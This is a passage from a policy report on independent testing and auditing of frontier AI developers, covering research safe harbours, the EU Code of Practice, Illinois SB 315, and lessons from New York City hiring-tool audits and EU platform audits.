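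A company can also seek its critics' private records through a lawsuit about something else. In 2025, while defending a case brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. It had some reason to ask, since Musk was OpenAI's rival as well as its opponent in court, and had once given the institute $10 million. But Encode said that it had no funding from Musk and that the demand also covered its private communications about a Californian AI safety bill. A small charity may hesitate to publish its next report if it expects to have to hand over its emails afterwards.

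Governments can apply pressure too. In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Ahmed. It accused them of pushing American platforms to censor speech. Ahmed, who is British and a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The dispute was more about social media than AI, but his organisation also tests chatbots.

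### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a company's products in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects those researchers from losing their accounts. Both would cover any flaw in a model's behaviour, including hate speech and other content that the usage policy prohibits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

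Under the proposal, a company would judge people by what they had done, so criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who stole data or published a dangerous exploit without warning would lose the protection, and illegal acts would remain illegal. To protect researchers' accounts, the company could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension. The proposal also rules out making a company the sole judge of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed at the time.

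A company's promise of protection can't shield researchers from criminal law. They still couldn't test whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, because creating such an image can itself be a crime. Disclosure rules may also require auditors to tell the company first and wait before publishing. Campaigners and journalists, who usually publish when they are ready, would have to give up some of that freedom to qualify.

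Stanford HAI notes that none of the seven developers surveyed by Longpre and colleagues offered researchers comprehensive protection. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, but exactly what that included remained unclear.

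Progress since then has been patchy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific flaws. The policies focused on technical weaknesses, whereas most real incidents involved harmful content, which campaigners tend to test for. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents as fragmented.

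In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also offer limited exemptions from their terms, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, and CyberScoop reports that they promise to support researchers against third-party claims. This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

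Brundage and colleagues would go further by having legislators create safe harbours that protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. They note that developers can put the same permissions on their websites now, without waiting for a law, and promise not to retaliate. Davidson and colleagues suggest a standard "research use" addition to every company's terms, with ethical oversight by the researcher's institution. That would suit universities well, but a newspaper or campaign group usually has no ethics board and would need another way to qualify.

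## Laws that require an independent evaluator

A law can require developers to work with external evaluators, who otherwise depend on a company to invite them or to tolerate testing it hasn't authorised. Developers' own policies leave them plenty of room to refuse. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to use external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to work with them "when available and feasible".

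When a review is compulsory, a company that dislikes the draft can't quietly drop out, as any company in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could have done. Outsiders expect a report and will notice if there isn't one. But the developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator, so the evaluator could still lose future contracts if the developer dislikes its findings.

A legal duty can also weaken a developer's reason to hire an evaluator with a good reputation. A voluntary review benefits the company only if people believe the result, whereas a compulsory one just has to satisfy the law. If a lenient auditor's report is enough, a compulsory market may reward leniency more than a voluntary one did. The risk depends largely on how the law defines independence and what it requires the auditor to examine.

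### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show in some other way that they do.

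An appendix to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to running their own tests. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. It gives no threshold for financial dependence, though an evaluator that earned 5% of its income from one developer would probably qualify and one that earned 80% probably wouldn't.

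Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a model's internals, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, so it can't easily train a model to pass.

There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company knows well. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not know of any other difference that would. Most new flagship models probably won't qualify. However, a model that went on sale before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if outsiders have never tested it, provided nobody has reasonable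 grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but because the company sets the terms of its offer, it might qualify for the exception by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept.

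Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They have to explain why they chose their evaluator, or why they had none, and attach any available outside reports that confidentiality obligations allow. They can't redact their own report unless national security law requires it. The public may get much less, because companies have to publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

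The Code also includes a limited safe harbour for independent evaluators who study models already on the market. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A company's disclosure policy can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except where publishing would, for example, materially increase the risk. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, by contrast, bans publishing some results altogether, although it covers internal models, which are not on the market.

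### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, so none has taken place yet. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators postponed the audits from 2027, and that amendments on auditors' qualifications and trade secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

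The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

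Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking. Their report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A disclosure like METR's, that one of its assessors was in job talks with Anthropic, would have to go in the report itself.

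The company publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Anthropic had a much broader right to redact METR's assessment, from which it could remove any non-public information. But the Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so they can't easily check whether the company made a redaction to protect a secret or to hide a failure.

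The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, so a clean report would mean little if the promises were as vague as those Stelling and colleagues found. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover, including risks from internal use and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company sets those thresholds.

### Illinois and the EU compared with California and New York

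California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use much the same definitions and thresholds as the Illinois law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But the Illinois audit requirement has "no analog" in either, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those two laws require large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that involved none could comply by disclosing that.

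*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York initially passed an audit requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use by companies that signed it | Signed; audits start in 2028 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
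| What outsiders have to do | Test the model, with two exceptions | Audit compliance every year | Nothing | Nothing |
| Definition of independence | No financial, operational or management dependence, and no control over conclusions | No financial interest in either direction, and no pay that depends on results | None | None |
| Who appoints the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one |
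| What the public sees | A summary of the developer's report, where necessary | The audit report, with redactions, and a summary | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments and outsiders' involvement | Much the same as in California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

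For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, or 100 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also test a model itself, whereas the Illinois attorney general can only sue. In Illinois, a company can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so an unfavourable audit report could become evidence against the company that paid for it. That gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

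The EU and Illinois also give outsiders different jobs. Under the EU's Code, they test the model but don't have to check whether staff respond to alerts. Illinois has them check the company's conduct, without requiring any tests. The Code probably wouldn't have required outside testing before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype behind most of it. An Illinois auditor could have asked whether OpenAI was following its own rules on internal use, though perhaps not until months after the attack.

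Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. Two older laws give some idea of how such a requirement works in practice.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor and posts the results on its website. Auditors mainly calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as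 a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law also imposes no duty to act on a bad result.

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to job applicants from 13 (3%). These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

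Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. As in Dye's analysis of withheld scores, an employer with a bad result can post nothing and leave people to assume the law doesn't apply to it. Posting nothing may also be cheaper, because fines could total at most about $547,500 a year, while a published disparity might lead to a much more expensive discrimination case.

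The published results were reassuring, perhaps for that reason. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8. They then collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, but found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Many audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, which could hide a problem. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 women who hadn't given their sex. The true selection rate for women would be 40 / 120, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8.

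In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026). The city received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to improve its enforcement.

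The Illinois law should avoid the worst of this. A company's revenue and computing power are easier to establish than how much weight a manager gives to a score, and most of the companies concerned are well known, so a missing audit will be obvious. But Illinois, like New York City, sets no pass mark of its own, and it has no central body to choose the auditors.

### The yearly audits of large online platforms

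The EU has required similar audits of large platforms for longer. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as removing illegal content and assessing risks to the public. The platform picks the auditor, but the independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

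Auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", they also make recommendations. The platform then has a month to explain how it will follow them, or to justify not doing so. It later publishes the audit report, with confidential material removed.

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Most of the auditors were big accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller company that specialises in testing AI systems. Although the platforms picked and paid their auditors, the auditors gave negative conclusions on some duties. But some auditors gave no conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating.

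In 2021, before the arrangement became law, the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that auditors could be captured by the few large platforms that hire them. Platforms also supply the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. An auditor can question these benchmarks, but one that accepts them may end up confirming that a platform has met its own interpretation of the law. Illinois auditors will be in a similar position with developers' frameworks.

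The Commission at least conducts its own investigations alongside the audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. An audit can help a regulator decide what to investigate, even if the auditor was too lenient for the regulator to rely on the audit alone.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Labelling a clean report with how much assurance it provides is one way to stop readers from trusting it too much. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from audits of limited length to continuous checks, that could serve as labels. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

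Suppose a company's rules say that someone must review every serious alert within an hour. In a basic audit, the auditor might read the rule and check 50 alerts that the company had picked. In a stronger audit, the auditor would pick the alerts and question the people on duty. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need reliable records that the company can't alter, to confirm that nobody had deleted any alerts beforehand. The auditors could conclude in all three cases that the company followed its rule, but the last audit would deserve far more trust.

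The Illinois law doesn't require a particular level of audit. Its auditors have broad rights to see documents, but they visit once a year and may struggle to find what the company hasn't shown them, so most of the audits will probably be near the bottom of the scale. If each report had to state its level, a developer with a stronger audit could advertise it, and buyers and insurers could ask other developers why their audits were weaker.

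### Checking and choosing the auditors

Under both the Code and the Illinois law, the developer judges whether an evaluator qualifies, and no outside body has to approve evaluators in advance. Accreditation would require a separate body to check an evaluator's skills, security and conflicts of interest before the evaluator could work. This would keep out firms that offer cheap, favourable reports without understanding the models. It could also keep out good small teams that can't afford the paperwork, much as AEF-1 favours evaluators with money. Accreditation would also reveal little about how thoroughly an accredited evaluator did a particular job.

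In US company accounting, regulators deal with this by inspecting finished audits. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards, re-examines a selection of their work, and can fine or ban them. Compulsory fees fund the board, so auditors and their clients cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

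There is some evidence that inspecting auditors helps. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed the board's inspections with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who could face an inspection were more likely to report that a client had weak controls or might go out of business. Even so, in 46% of the audits that the board reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But these problems occurred in a profession with detailed standards and a century of experience, both of which AI auditors lack.

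An AI oversight board would have to work differently, because a ban is less frightening to an auditor with few clients. By the earlier formula, softening a report pays if the income at stake, *F*, is greater than *q* × *L*, the chance of discovery times the loss that follows. Take the auditor that would lose eight years of fees by reporting plainly. If a ban costs it nine years of fees from each of *n* clients, the threat works only if

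*q* × 9*n* > 8

If the board inspects one audit in five and always spots a softened report, *q* is 0.2 and the auditor needs at least five clients for the threat to work. For an auditor with two clients, the board would have to inspect about 45% of audits. There are so few frontier developers that a board could review half of all audits, or even every one.

A law could instead reduce *F* by having someone other than the developer assign the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment. In the EU, the Commission can already appoint its own experts for official investigations. In Illinois, large developers will pay the state a share of the cost of running the law, and legislators could extend this fee to cover the audits. A state agency could then draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified ones, after letting the developer object to any with ties to a rival. With perhaps half a dozen names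 on the list, developers would still meet the same auditors every few years, but they couldn't drop one for writing a harsh report.

### Cost, scarce experts and box-ticking

Audits take money and staff time, and a compulsory test can delay a release. The money is the smaller problem for the companies concerned. To use invented figures, an audit that took ten people a full year at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, which is 1% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold and far less for the biggest developers. The real cost would have to be many times higher to seriously burden a large developer. Smaller developers are exempt in Illinois, and the Code offers them help from the AI Office.

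Finding people to do the evaluations is harder. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, so fifteen assessments of that size a year would need about nine full-time people. A full audit covers more than one question, so the true number might be 50 or 100. That is more than the field can easily spare now, but a guaranteed market would give people a reason to train for the work. Accountants and security auditors could also do much of the record-checking, leaving the specialists to examine the models.

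Regulators need the same experts as auditors do. The drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and noted that the UK institute had recruited from leading developers by offering unusually high pay and hiring fast. If a law led most of the available experts to work for auditors, too few might be left in government to read the audit reports critically.

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for the safety of frontier AI. New York City also passed its audit law before there were agreed standards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city largely left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could therefore hire the auditor whose methods suited it.

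Waiting for standards before requiring audits would slow the development of those standards, because auditors develop them partly by doing audits and arguing about the results. In the meantime, auditors can at least check facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised to run before a release. A law could also require auditors to publish their criteria before they start, so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the client.

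If auditors stick to what is easy to check, though, they may confirm that a meeting took place without asking whether anyone there could have stopped the release. The Illinois law tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. The audits could still encourage box-ticking by making frameworks vaguer, because a company is much less likely to be fined for breaking a vague promise than a specific one. Companies have to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, which may embarrass some of them into keeping their promises specific. A firmer solution would be for the state to require a few minimum commitments in every framework, such as a fixed time for responding to serious alerts, and have the auditor check those first.
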